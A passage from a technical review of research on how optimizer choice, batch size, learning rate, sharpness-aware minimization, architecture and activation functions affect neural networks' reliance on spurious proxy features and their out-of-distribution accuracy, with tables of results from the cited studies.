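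*Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* covers more than 20,000 trained models and ten datasets. It compares models matched by ordinary accuracy, and it also compares the best accuracy each optimizer reached on the changed data, which the table gives in per cent. The non-adaptive methods are plain SGD and SGD with either of two kinds of momentum, and the adaptive ones are Adam and RMSProp. The Backgrounds Challenge results cover only momentum SGD and Adam.

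| Dataset | What changes in testing | Best non-adaptive | Best adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | the link between colour and label reverses | 40.6 | 89.3 |
| Rotated MNIST | the angle of the digits | 95.4 | 96.4 |
| VLCS | the collection the photos come from | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| PACS | pictures are now artworks | 89.6 | 89.3 |
| Office-Home | pictures are now artworks | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| Terra Incognita | the location of the wildlife camera | 63.2 | 62.3 |
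| DomainNet | pictures are now clip art | 62.2 | 58.5 |
| Backgrounds Challenge | backgrounds come from other images | 80.1 | 77.9 |
| Amazon reviews | the reviewers | 54.7 | 53.3 |
| CivilComments | scores count the worst identity group | 60.1 | 46.8 |

The non-adaptive methods do better on eight of the ten datasets and in both further tests with other architectures. In four of these ten cases, the difference is less than one percentage point.

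Most of these datasets don't test reliance on a known proxy, but the ones Vasudeva and colleagues chose do, so both sets of results could be right. Only CivilComments appears in both groups of datasets, though Colored MNIST and the Backgrounds Challenge also have a recognizable proxy.

Colored MNIST does not strongly support adaptive methods, despite RMSProp's best score of 89.3%. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels at random, so a network that read the digits perfectly and ignored colour would score about 85%. To reach 89.3%, a network must have used colour in the direction that happened to be right in the test, opposite to most of its training data. That score came from the best of 200 RMSProp runs, chosen with the test data, and the run seems to have been lucky. The ten best RMSProp runs averaged 52.8%, and the ten best Adam runs 52.4%. Both averages are well above momentum SGD's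 29.8%, but the researchers attribute the gap to the adaptive methods memorizing noisy labels instead of learning the colour. With a larger network, ResNet-20, momentum SGD scored slightly higher than Adam, at 33.5% against 31.5%, and both mostly followed the colour.

Momentum SGD beat Adam by 2.2 points on the Backgrounds Challenge, whereas Vasudeva and colleagues found Adam ahead by 1.6 points on Waterbirds with large batches. Both tests put objects on misleading backgrounds, but the Backgrounds Challenge models trained on ImageNet from scratch, while the Waterbirds models started from pretrained weights and had a much more misleading training set. Both gaps are too small to be strong evidence for either optimizer.

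The results really conflict on CivilComments. In the broad comparison, the best non-adaptive method beat the best adaptive one by 13 points, while Vasudeva and colleagues found Adam ahead by 3.4 points in their better-tuned runs. Differences in model selection can't easily explain this, since both groups selected models by worst-group accuracy and reported the same metric.

The amount of tuning doesn't explain Adam's poor score either, because the broad comparison included 543 runs of momentum SGD and 554 of Adam on this dataset. The range of learning rates might explain it. The researchers searched between 0.00001 and 0.01 for every optimizer, starting from values drawn uniformly from that range. Engineers usually fine-tune BERT-style models with Adam at a few times 0.00001, close to the bottom of the range, and fewer than 1% of uniform draws would fall below 0.0001. The automated search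 could still have moved toward lower values, so this is only a possible explanation.

The broad comparison also used a different model, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with batches of 16, while Vasudeva and colleagues used BERT with much larger batches in their main runs. Still, their Adam models scored 66% to 70%, about 20 points above the best Adam model in the broad comparison, which suggests that the broad comparison's Adam runs were far from what Adam can achieve on this dataset. In Vasudeva and colleagues' small-batch comparison, the SGD baseline seems to have trained badly instead. Given these poor baselines, the CivilComments results don't favour either family of optimizers.

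### The reply from rare classes

The main argument for Muon is that the weaker features are often the ones a designer wants a network to learn. In their study of Muon, Vasudeva and colleagues argue this using imbalanced data, where some classes or groups have far fewer examples than others.

They analyse a linear classifier trained with squared error on classes whose average inputs point in perpendicular directions. Each class then forms its own component, with a strength proportional to its share of the data. Starting from zero, GD initially learns a class with 50% of the examples 2.5 times as fast as one with 20%. Spectral descent learns each class at the same rate until it has fitted that class. They prove that when the rarest class is rare enough, spectral descent's advantage on that class grows at least linearly with time until it has fitted the class. Rescaling GD's steps to a constant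 size doesn't remove the advantage. Both methods eventually reach the same solution, so the benefit depends on stopping early.

To test this with a proxy, the researchers coloured MNIST digits so that the colour matched the digit in 99% of training images. On new images whose colour didn't match the digit, Muon improved much earlier than momentum methods with plain or sign-based steps. Colour corresponded to the strongest components of these images, and the shape of the digit to weaker ones. This result doesn't contradict the paper by Dragutinović and colleagues, who used a proxy weaker than the intended feature and would predict Muon's advantage with a stronger one.

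On Dominoes images, where the digit is again the easier feature, Muon had higher worst-group accuracy than SGD throughout training. It led Adam early on, but the two ended up about equal. Muon also beat SGD on CelebA and MultiNLI after extensive tuning for worst-group accuracy. Adam did better than Muon on MultiNLI and about as well on CelebA when fine-tuning lasted longer. These results support using an optimizer other than SGD when the proxy is strong, but they don't show that Muon is safer than Adam. Giving rare groups more weight in the loss had an effect similar to switching to Muon, but stronger, though it requires knowing the groups.

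Muon's advantage over Adam is clearer for rare items in text. Vasudeva and colleagues trained small language models on simple children's stories and found that Muon learned both rare and frequent words faster than Adam. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) examines how language models store associations, such as facts about people. On biographical questions in which some facts appeared much more often than others, models trained with Muon did better than those trained with Adam, especially on the rare facts.

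However, storing rare facts well is different from learning an intended rule. Someone's birthplace doesn't follow from other people's birthplaces, so a model has to store it separately. In the routing task, storing each pairing separately was the failure. A tendency to represent every component of the data separately could produce both results. When a proxy fails on a few training examples, this tendency could help a network learn the intended feature behind those exceptions, or could help it memorize them one by one. Accuracy on new exceptions can distinguish the two, and Muon did better on new exceptions with the coloured digits.

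## Whether batch size, learning rate and flatness change the answer

An optimizer's bias can depend on its settings, although experiments usually compare "Adam" or "Muon" with "SGD" as if each had a single bias. The margin theorems show that the solution Adam tends toward depends on the stability constant, the learning rate schedule and the batch size. Batch size also matters for Muon, and the learning rate alone can change a network's accuracy on proxy-free tests by tens of percentage points.

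### What noise does to a sign

With small batches, an optimizer has only a noisy estimate of the full gradient. For SGD the noise averages out, so the average step over many batches is the one the full gradient would give. This isn't true of signGD, because it keeps only the sign of each batch's gradient, and the average of those signs differs from the sign of the full gradient.

Take one weight with full gradient g, and suppose that the gradients of single examples scatter around g in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The gradient of a batch of b examples then scatters with standard deviation σ/√b, and it has the right sign with probability

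p = ½ + ½ erf(√(b/2) · |g|/σ).

Here erf is the error function, which rises from 0 in an almost straight line and then levels off at 1. SignGD steps in the right direction with probability p and in the wrong one with probability 1 − p, so its average step is the learning rate times 2p − 1:

η · erf(√(b/2) · |g|/σ) ≈ η · √(2b/π) · |g|/σ when the noise is large.

Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, take this formula from earlier work by Compagnoni and colleagues. When noise dominates, signGD's average step is proportional to the gradient, like SGD's.

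If the two weights with gradients 1 and 0.01 both have σ = 10, signGD with full batches moves them equally. With batches of 10,000, the ratio of its average steps is about 12.5 to 1, and with one example per step it is about 100 to 1, the same as for SGD. These ratios apply only if both gradients are equally noisy. If the second gradient is smaller only because its feature is a hundred times smaller in scale, its noise is a hundred times smaller too, and signGD moves both weights equally on average at any batch size.

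Small batches make Adam favour common features over rare ones, though less than SGD does, and Adam still evens out differences in scale. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* shows that with one example per step and β₂ close to 1, Adam moves each weight roughly in proportion to its average gradient divided by the root mean square of its single-example gradients. Suppose one weight has a gradient of 1 on every example, and another has a gradient of 1 on 1% of examples and 0 on the rest. Full-batch Adam moves them equally, while SGD moves the first 100 times as far as the second. Adam with single examples moves the first 10 times as far, because its average gradient is 100 times as large but its root mean square gradient is only 10 times as large.

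This also explains why Adam reaches gradient descent's solution on some datasets. In each example from those datasets, all coordinates have the same absolute value, as in (2, 2, 2, −2). Every weight then has the same denominator, so Adam doesn't change the relative sizes of the updates.

Momentum works against the effect of small batches because it averages the gradients before signGD takes their signs. This fits the theorem that Signum stays biased toward the L∞ margin at every batch size if its momentum parameter is sufficiently close to 1.

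### Small batches in Muon

Jacobs and Burkholz derive the corresponding result for Muon in *From Parallel to Sequential*. In the two-layer linear network, full-batch spectral descent lets every feature's response s grow at the same rate, √s, until it reaches its final value L. With strong noise, the average behaviour becomes

ds/dt = √s (L − s).

The factor L − s appears again, so stronger features grow faster. For a proxy of strength 2, an intended feature of strength 1 and a starting value of 0.001, the proxy now reaches its halfway point first, at about 1.2, compared with about 1.7 for the intended feature. With full batches, the intended feature came first.

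However, the ordering is weaker than under gradient descent. When the proxy is half learned, the intended feature has reached about 32% of its final size, compared with 4% under gradient descent. Adding layers widens this gap, but a smaller starting value hardly does. In the limit of infinitely many layers, noisy spectral descent follows the same equation as gradient descent in a two-layer network. The derivation assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction and shrinks as the loss falls, and that the weights already line up with the features. Jacobs and Burkholz suspect that the equal-noise assumption makes their equation predict a milder ordering than they saw in simulations, where Muon, trained on one example at a time, learned five features one after another, with or without momentum.

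Noise can also change which solution training reaches. Another experiment used a 20-layer linear network and 40 training examples with 100 coordinates, of which only five mattered. Full-batch signGD fitted the examples with a solution spread over many coordinates. With one example per step, or with artificial noise added to the full gradient, signGD found the five that mattered. In a two-layer version, adding noise gave a solution closer to the right one, but not an exact match.

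Jacobs and Burkholz tested whether this carries over to transformers by measuring effective rank, roughly the number of directions a weight matrix uses. A matrix with exactly k nonzero singular values, all equal, has effective rank k. They trained a small vision transformer on ImageNet with Muon, using batches of 256 to 6,144 images. Smaller batches gave lower effective ranks at all three learning rates. In the matrix that determines attention, effective rank rose by about 42% from the smallest batch size to the largest. They found similar trends on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

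Batch size had a tiny effect on effective rank in a language model with 162 million parameters. Increasing the batch size from 256 to 1,024 raised the summed effective rank of the model's layers by 0.6% (from 42,928 to 43,182) at a fixed learning rate, and by 0.3% when the learning rate grew with the batch size. These differences exceed the variation between runs. But all runs used the same 3.2 billion tokens, so those with the smallest batches took four times as many steps as those with the largest, which may account for part of the difference.

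These experiments measured rank and accuracy, not reliance on a proxy. A lower rank could mean that a network has not learned a faint proxy, or that it has learned a strong one and little else. The most relevant evidence is the pixel experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues, where networks trained with Muon relied on the proxy more than those trained with SGD even with batches of only 64, though the small batches may have reduced the difference.

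### Learning rate

Barsbey and colleagues measured reliance on proxies more directly. They trained networks at learning rates from very low to the point where training broke down, and stopped each run once the network classified all its training images correctly. Most runs used SGD with a constant learning rate, batches of 100 and no weight decay. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy (%) across learning rates on test images where the proxy is unrelated to the label. Each dataset has ten classes, so a network that followed only the proxy would score about 10%.

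| Dataset | Proxy | Training images where proxy and label conflict | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | colour of the digit | 2.5% | 68.3–91.5 | 55.7–86.4 |
| Double MNIST | a second digit | 2.5% | 85.4–95.6 | 42.0–95.7 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | a digit joined to the photograph | 10% | 26.2–47.5 | 23.3–34.4 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | type of image distortion | 10% | 35.2–47.8 | 36.3–45.5 |

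Larger learning rates generally gave higher accuracy, but the effect depended heavily on the network. In a fully connected network, accuracy varied by only 3.4 points on Colored MNIST and by 0.1 points on MNIST-CIFAR (with 25% conflicting images). On an artificial task, however, a fully connected network's accuracy went from 55.3% to 85.7%. The label in that task depended on whether a string of bits had an odd number of ones, and the proxy was the same property of a shorter string.

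The same pattern appeared with Adam on Colored MNIST and with AdamW in a pretrained vision transformer. The transformer's worst-group accuracy on CelebA ranged from 40.9% to 48.2%. These figures aren't comparable with the CelebA results above, because Barsbey and colleagues describe gender as the label and hair colour as the proxy, the reverse of the usual task.

Their Colored MNIST results allow a rough comparison between changing the learning rate and changing the optimizer. With a ResNet-50, they tried PSGD, which rescales SGD's steps using an estimate of the loss's curvature. Its best accuracy was 93.1%, against 86.4% for SGD, a gap of 6.7 points. The gap between SGD's best and worst learning rates was 31 points. This comparison somewhat favours the learning rate, because the range includes rates that a careful engineer would reject. The PSGD runs also used a different schedule.

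Tuning SGD's learning rate could have reduced Adam's lead over SGD with a ResNet-18 in the Dominoes experiment by Vasudeva and colleagues. They started SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, the lowest rate Barsbey and colleagues used for the same network on similar images. In Barsbey and colleagues' experiments, accuracy varied by 21 points depending on the learning rate. The two groups used different measures and training schedules, so the comparison doesn't show that tuning would have reduced the lead.

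### Why large steps might help

Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect to confident mistakes. At any learning rate, the network first learns the easier proxy, so it gets examples right when the proxy matches the label and wrong when the two conflict. With a high learning rate, the weights and output scores grow quickly. Each conflicting example then has a large loss while each matching example has almost none, so the conflicting examples dominate the gradient.

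Suppose one example in 40 conflicts with the proxy, and the network's score is +1 on matching examples and −1 on the conflicting one. With the logistic loss, the conflicting example contributes about 7% of the total size of the gradients. If the scores grow to +5 and −5, it contributes 79%. It contributes half when the scores reach ±log 39 ≈ ±3.7, which is also where the proxy weights stopped growing in LaBonte and Muthukumar's model. With small steps, a network would approach this point gradually and could then memorize the conflicting examples. A large step can overshoot it, and the conflicting examples then push the network away from the proxy.

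In the experiments, accuracy without the proxy's help correlated strongly with the largest share of the loss that conflicting examples reached during training. At a large learning rate, neurons that responded mostly to the intended feature early in training nearly always still did at the end, but neurons that responded mostly to the proxy often changed. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 after 1,000 steps gave almost all the benefit of keeping it at 0.1. This is consistent with the effect arising early, but none of these results isolates the mistakes as the cause.

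Puli and colleagues had suggested a different reason, that large learning rates keep a network from reaching the largest-margin classifier and so make its scores more even. Barsbey and colleagues compared the average losses on matching and conflicting examples in two of their datasets and found that they were less even at the large learning rate, which counts against this suggestion.

The explanation by Barsbey and colleagues requires training examples on which the proxy fails. If the proxy always matches the label, as the added pixel did in the main experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues, a network that follows it makes no training mistakes that would push it away from the proxy. Barsbey and colleagues also chose proxies that are easier than the intended feature, so their results don't show what a large learning rate does when the proxy is fainter than the intended feature.

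The effect of the learning rate is also hard to separate from the effects of other settings. With a ResNet-18 on MNIST-CIFAR, varying the learning rate gave a best accuracy of 47.5%, compared with 46.2% for varying the batch size and 46.4% for varying momentum. Momentum of 0.99 multiplies the total contribution of each gradient by 100, so it acts partly as a larger learning rate.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

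Flatness offers another possible way to reduce reliance on proxies. A minimum of the loss is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Many researchers have expected flat minima to generalize better, though the evidence is mixed. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, looks for them by taking two gradients per step. It first moves a distance ρ uphill to

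w̃ = w + ρ g/‖g‖,

then computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights:

w ← w − η ∇L(w̃).

In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) attribute SAM's benefit under changed conditions to its uphill step rather than to flatness. They argue that this step weakens the features a network has already learned well, which leaves more gradient for the others.

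Suppose, with invented numbers, that an easy feature contributes 3 to the score for the correct class and a hard feature contributes 1, each through an output weight of 1. Moving the output weights a distance of 0.5 uphill on the loss lowers the easy feature's weight to about 0.53 and the hard feature's to about 0.84, because the loss depends more on the easy feature's weight. The score falls from 4 to about 2.4, which makes the example's gradient about 4.5 times as large. The layers below also receive their gradient through the changed weights, so a larger share of it goes to the hard feature. Springer and colleagues applied these two effects separately in a toy task where the easy feature was a straight line and the hard one a spiral. Each effect helped the model learn the spiral, and together they matched a version of SAM that moved only the output weights uphill.

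They then trained networks on datasets with two features and refitted a linear readout for each feature on data where the two were unrelated. SAM lowered the readout's error on the harder feature from 20.9% to 15.1% on CelebA, from 12.7% to 10.2% on Dominoes images, and from 21.8% to 19.7% on Waterbirds. The Waterbirds difference, however, is about the size of the spread between runs.

These improvements don't necessarily make a network safer. Springer and colleagues call a feature hard if SGD represents it less well. By this measure, the hard features were gender in CelebA and the background in Waterbirds, which are the proxies in the usual versions of these tasks. SAM improved the representation of both these proxies and the intended features, hair colour and the birds, but the readouts don't show which feature the network's original output used. A proxy therefore isn't always the easier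 feature, at least in networks that start from ImageNet weights.

Barsbey and colleagues measured the network's own predictions and found that a later variant of SAM did almost as well as a large learning rate on Colored MNIST (91.0% against 92.2%) but much worse on MNIST-CIFAR (34.1% against 47.5%).

More recent theory suggests that the idea of balance is too simple. *Minor First, Major Last* (Moon, Si and Yun, 2026) studies linear networks in which each input coordinate has its own weight in every layer. With one layer, SAM tends towards the same solution as gradient descent. With two layers, a network trained with SAM relies on weak coordinates early in training and shifts to stronger ones later. If the loss goes to zero and the network's direction converges, it still ends at the solution that gradient descent tends towards. How far the shift has gone at a given time depends on the size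 of the starting weights. The theory of this shift covers only a single training example, but experiments on real data showed similar behaviour.

They also analyse a version of SAM that moves every weight uphill by the same amount ρ, where the starting weights can determine the outcome. In one example with coordinates 1 and 2 and ρ = 1, the weights on the smaller coordinate start at 1.5 and those on the larger one at 0.9. The uphill step makes the larger coordinate's weights negative, and the next update shrinks them. The network ends up using only the smaller coordinate, whereas gradient descent would favour the larger one.

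If SAM favours weak features early in training, it may make a model rely less on a strong proxy but more on a weak one, as Adam and Muon may. Moon and colleagues don't test this, because none of the coordinates in their theory is a proxy.

### How a tuning effect can look like an optimizer effect

The clearest example of batch size changing how optimizers compare comes from language models, where most engineers had regarded SGD as unusable. Srećković and colleagues trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens, tuning learning rate and momentum for both SGD and Adam. Adam did far better with batches of 1,024 sequences, but SGD with momentum nearly matched it with batches of 64.

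The formula for the average sign suggests why. While noise dominates, a larger batch makes signGD's average step longer, in proportion to √b, but leaves SGD's unchanged. If the number of tokens is fixed, a run with batches of 1,024 has a sixteenth as many steps as one with batches of 64. Adam can make up for this with better steps, but SGD can't. When Srećković and colleagues allowed more steps, SGD caught up considerably even with larger batches. SGD also beat Adam on a billion-parameter model after 850,000 steps with batches of 16. This result qualifies the remark by Dragutinović and colleagues that nobody knows how to train large models with SGD, although such small batches use hardware inefficiently.

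The study's results on rare words are the most relevant to proxies. With large batches, SGD lagged behind Adam most on the rarest words, which looks like the bias toward strong features that the theory predicts. With small batches, this extra lag disappeared, even though word frequencies were just as uneven. Someone who compared the optimizers only at 1,024 sequences per batch could easily have concluded that SGD neglects rare words in general.

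*Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap* (Zhang, Islamov and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to images, genomes and molecules. In most settings, SGD reached a lower training loss with small batches and Adam with large ones, but the batch size at which the advantage switched varied widely. Adam was better at every batch size for a transformer trained on the human genome one letter at a time. SGD was better for a ResNet-50 on a large image collection, even with batches of 65,536. In one image experiment where Adam had earlier had a clear lead, a newer network design together with gradient clipping (a cap on the size of each gradient) shrank the lead by about 93%.

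Neither study measured reliance on a proxy, but both show what a fair comparison of optimizers requires. Each optimizer needs its own search over learning rate and momentum at each batch size. Srećković and colleagues used a momentum of 0.98 for SGD in their longer runs, well above the usual 0.9. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues found that at batch sizes close to one, Adam improved when they tuned β₁ and β₂ separately. The search range must be wide enough that the best values don't lie at its edge. Giving each optimizer the same number of runs doesn't guarantee this, as the CivilComments results suggested. Clipping, weight decay and the learning rate schedule also need to be the same across optimizers or equally well tuned.

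Researchers must also choose both optimizers' settings by the same criterion, either ordinary validation accuracy or worst-group accuracy. They should compare networks at equal training loss as well as at the end of training, because reliance on a proxy can rise or fall during training. Changing the batch size while keeping the amount of data fixed also changes the number of steps, so the safest design gives both optimizers the same batch size and repeats the comparison at several sizes, with enough random seeds to measure how much the results vary.

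Comparing a single pair of tuned networks isn't enough, so a researcher should measure reliance on the proxy across the whole range of usable learning rates for each optimizer. If SGD at a higher learning rate relies on the proxy as little as Adam does, at the same training loss, then the difference between them at their default settings comes from tuning.

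## Whether architecture, data and chance outweigh the optimizer

Most comparisons so far have changed the optimizer or its settings while keeping the network and data the same. An effect found this way can be real but still small compared with the effects of the architecture, the data or the random seed. Researchers disagree about how large the optimizer's effect is relative to these.

### The case for designing optimizers

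*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field judges optimizers by speed because it borrowed its ideas from convex problems. In a convex problem the loss is shaped like a bowl, so any working optimizer reaches the bottom and only speed matters. A neural network's loss has many minima, and different optimizers can end in different ones. On this view, the architecture determines which functions a network can represent, while the optimizer and the data help determine which of them training can reach. Pascanu and colleagues want researchers to design optimizers for properties such as sparsity, even if training becomes slower. They think this matters most for large pretrained models, where an engineer can no longer change the architecture but can still choose how to fine-tune.

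In one case, Pascanu and colleagues compared how much networks forget when trained with different optimizers. Adam rescales each weight's step separately, whereas the optimizer Shampoo also accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradients of others. They trained a small network on three versions of MNIST in turn, each with its pixels shuffled in a different fixed way. They tuned SGD, AdamW and Shampoo separately and ran each from the same ten sets of starting weights. The Shampoo networks ended with the best average accuracy because they forgot less of the earlier versions. Their activations also had a lower effective rank. In a similar test, with networks trained on one pair of digits after another, the Adam network was accurate only on the last pair, and lowering its learning rate didn't help. The Shampoo network kept some accuracy on earlier pairs.

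The lower rank is surprising because Shampoo without its running averages takes the same step as spectral descent, which used more directions than SGD in the routing task by Dragutinović and colleagues. However, one result concerns activations and the other weights, and the tasks have little in common, so an optimizer's effect on rank may not carry over between tasks.

The other case concerns sparsity. An older method, Powerpropagation, replaces each weight θ with φ|φ|^(α−1), with α > 1, and trains φ instead. Weights near zero then get tiny gradients and tend to stay there, so an engineer can delete many of them after training. Pascanu and colleagues point out that one can instead leave the network as it is and multiply each weight's gradient by |θ|^β.

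For positive weights and very small steps, a short calculation gives the exponent. If g is the gradient with respect to θ, then φ changes at the rate −αφ^(α−1)g. Since θ = φ^α, it changes αφ^(α−1) times as fast as φ, which gives

dθ/dt = −α² θ^(2−2/α) g.

So β = 2 − 2/α. When α = 2, β is 1, and the optimizer multiplies each gradient by the weight itself. This gives the same equation as the two-layer linear network described earlier, in which the response s = a² grew in proportion to s(L − s). A one-layer network with this optimizer would therefore learn strong features before weak ones, as a two-layer network does under gradient descent.

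The same preference can thus come from the architecture or the optimizer, and which one we credit is partly a matter of convention. Pascanu and colleagues consider this objection to their position. They accept that changing how a network is parameterized may achieve whatever an optimizer can, but reply that some preferences are easier to build into the optimizer.

Neither case includes a proxy, and Pascanu and colleagues describe both as closer to thought experiments than to new methods. An optimizer that favours sparse networks would favour whichever features become strongest early in training, and those could be proxies.

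### Networks found by guessing

If most of the preference lies in the architecture, then networks found without gradients should generalize too. Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested this in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023) with a method they call guess and check. They drew a network's weights at random and redrew them all until the network classified every training example correctly.

Chiang and colleagues used LeNet, a small image classifier with more than 10,000 weights, on two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images. They kept the training sets to 2 to 32 images because a random rule has only a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of fitting n two-class examples, or 1 in 65,536 for 16 examples. LeNet can fit such a set and still misclassify all 10,000 test images, but the networks found by guessing weights at random had test accuracy comparable to those trained with SGD. Chiang and colleagues explain this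 with the "volume hypothesis", that weights that generalize well fill far more of weight space than weights that fit the training data but generalize badly. They compared networks only at similar losses, after normalizing the weights, and they acknowledge that SGD would otherwise have looked much better.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the agreement between SGD and guessing depended on the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn them between −1 and 1, which is unusually large for SGD. Large weights produce large scores, so the loss and gradients are tiny as soon as the network gets the training examples right, and it hardly improves after that. Using 16 images of zeros and sevens and these starting weights, Peleg and Hein got 83.6% accuracy with SGD and 82.8% with guessing. With a standard initialization, SGD reached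 96.3%. Guessing didn't improve, because rescaling a layer's weights doesn't change this kind of network's predictions.

Peleg and Hein then varied the network's width and depth. Making it wider improved SGD's accuracy but had little effect on guessing, so they attribute this benefit to SGD. Making it deeper lowered the accuracy of both methods by similar amounts, so they attribute the drop to the architecture.

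Theoretical results are also mixed. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied networks that reconstruct a simple matrix from a few measurements. They proved that as the network gets wider, guess and check becomes no better than drawing one set of weights and ignoring the data. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent generalizes well on this problem. But the 2025 paper also proved that for linear networks with normalized weights, guess and check's generalization becomes perfect as depth increases. The width result covers activation functions such as tanh, but not ReLU, which most of the networks discussed here use.

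Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a result for ReLU networks of any depth. They consider a network of width W and depth D, drawn at random from all those that fit n training examples. If a smaller network of width w and depth d can represent the true rule, the error on new examples is at most about

w d W D / n,

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The larger network can contain the smaller one in an enormous number of ways, so weights that compute the simple rule greatly outnumber weights that merely memorize.

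The theorem covers error on new examples from the same source as the training data, so a proxy that never fails in training would satisfy it just as well as the intended rule would. The counting argument suggests that a random draw would usually produce whichever rule needs the smaller network, and that could easily be the proxy. If so, the architecture would favour proxies even without an optimizer.

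Training examples where the proxy fails would help, but only with enough data. If the proxy fails on 1% of examples, a network with an overall error rate of 0.1% could still get a tenth of those exceptions wrong. By this bound, the number of training examples needed for a given accuracy on the exceptions is inversely proportional to their share of the data.

### Matching SGD by other means

In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by gradient descent, using all 50,000 images for every step to remove the noise that comes from minibatches. At SGD's usual settings, this gave 75.42% accuracy, compared with 95.70% for SGD. Training for ten times as many passes through the data, with a gentler learning rate schedule, raised accuracy to 87.36%, and limiting the size of the gradient raised it to 93.85%. Accuracy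 reached 95.68% with a higher learning rate and a penalty on the size of the gradient within small blocks of images, which imitates the implicit penalty that SGD gets from its finite steps.

So minibatch noise isn't necessary for good accuracy on this dataset. But the architecture alone didn't produce that accuracy, since the same network scored 20 points lower before Geiping and colleagues changed its training. They replaced an implicit bias of SGD with an explicit one. They measured only ordinary accuracy, so the networks trained with and without minibatch noise could still differ in how much they rely on a proxy.

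Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared individual functions instead of average accuracy. They trained between 10,000 and a million networks on the same data, stopping each one when it first classified the whole training set correctly, and counted how often each function appeared. They treated two networks as computing the same function if they labelled a set of test examples identically. They then used a theory of very wide networks to estimate how likely a randomly drawn network that fits the training data would be to compute each function.

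Mingard and colleagues found that the probability of an optimizer finding a given function closely matched that function's probability under random sampling of the network's parameters. This held across several architectures and datasets, for Adam and RMSProp as well as SGD. Among functions that fit the training data, the probabilities under random sampling varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and the optimizers mostly found functions from the tiny fraction with the highest probabilities. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the architecture's preference for some functions over others has the main effect and that the optimizer's preference has a smaller one, which was slight but measurable on MNIST. Peleg and Hein object that the estimate of the random-sampling probabilities assumes infinitely wide networks and so doesn't apply to practical ones.

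The definition of a function is a bigger limitation for proxies, because it compares networks only on test examples from the same source as the training data. In the example with the added pixel, a network that reads the digit and one that reads the pixel would label all of those images identically and so count as one function. A small correction on ordinary images therefore doesn't rule out a large difference on images where the proxy fails. Repeating the experiment with images whose pixel and digit don't match would test this directly.

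### Changing the activation function

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues tested a proxy. They attribute much of the simplicity bias to the ReLU activation function, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. They replaced ReLU with a curve defined by about 50 points. In each round of an outer training loop, they trained a new network with the current curve, then adjusted the curve to improve accuracy on separate validation data.

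In their proxy experiment, Teney and colleagues joined an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph in each training image, and either half was enough to predict the label. A network with ReLU activations relied on the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph predicted the label. They then learned one activation function using validation images where only the photograph predicted the label, and another using images where only the digit did. Each function made the network rely more on the half that was predictive in its validation images.

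This is good evidence that architecture can affect which feature a network uses. It doesn't show that architecture determines which one, because networks with either activation function relied mainly on the digit after enough training. Even before then, accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on images where only the photograph was informative. The method also requires validation data in which the proxy fails.

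On ordinary image classification, a search starting from ReLU arrived at a curve much like GELU, a widely used smooth variant. Teney and colleagues suggest that researchers had already found a nearly optimal choice by trial and error. But both searches selected for accuracy on ordinary test images, where a proxy can be as useful as the intended feature. The gains from searching were larger on tabular data and arithmetic tasks, where the right function has sharp changes or repeating patterns.

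### Where a shortcut sits in the network

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) varied the dataset, architecture, proxy frequency and optimizer. Their proxies were a small digit blended into the corner of CIFAR-10 photographs, the background in Waterbirds, and the link between gender and hair colour in CelebA. For each dataset, they made a clean version in which the proxy was uninformative, then replaced either 15 of every 16 images or 127 of every 128 with versions in which the proxy matched the label.

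Tsoy and Konstantinov separated two ways biased data can do harm. Early layers can encode the proxy, which makes it easy for later layers to use, or they can forget the intended feature, which leaves later layers with less information about it. They measured encoding by training the early layers on clean data and the later ones on biased data, then checking how much of the extra error from the biased data disappeared. They measured forgetting by training the early layers on biased data and the later ones on clean data, then checking how much of the extra error remained. Moving the boundary between early and later layers showed where each effect arose.

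Shortcut learning was spread across the network. The early and middle layers did most of the encoding of the shortcut, while most of the forgetting of features useful on clean images happened in the final layers. In a pretrained ResNet-18, biased training with a clearly visible watermark raised the error on clean images from 4.3% to 25.3%. Training only the final layer on clean data removed 76% of that increase, which is consistent with the success of last-layer retraining.

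The table gives the percentage of the variation in these locations that each factor explains.

| Factor | Encoding, fine-tuned | Forgetting, fine-tuned | Encoding, from scratch | Forgetting, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 45.7 | 14.7 | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Architecture | 26.3 | 9.1 | 23.1 | 13.7 |
| Proxy frequency | 0.4 | 21.0 | 0.4 | 4.6 |
| Optimizer | 3.3 | 33.5 | 0.6 | 2.1 |

In the fine-tuned networks, dataset and architecture together explain 83.8% of the variation in where encoding happens, while proxy frequency and optimizer together explain 57.0% of the variation in where forgetting happens. The paper's introduction gives these figures as 87.0% and 62.3%, without explaining the difference. In networks trained from scratch, dataset and architecture are the main factors for both, explaining 79.4% of the variation for encoding and 51.8% for forgetting.

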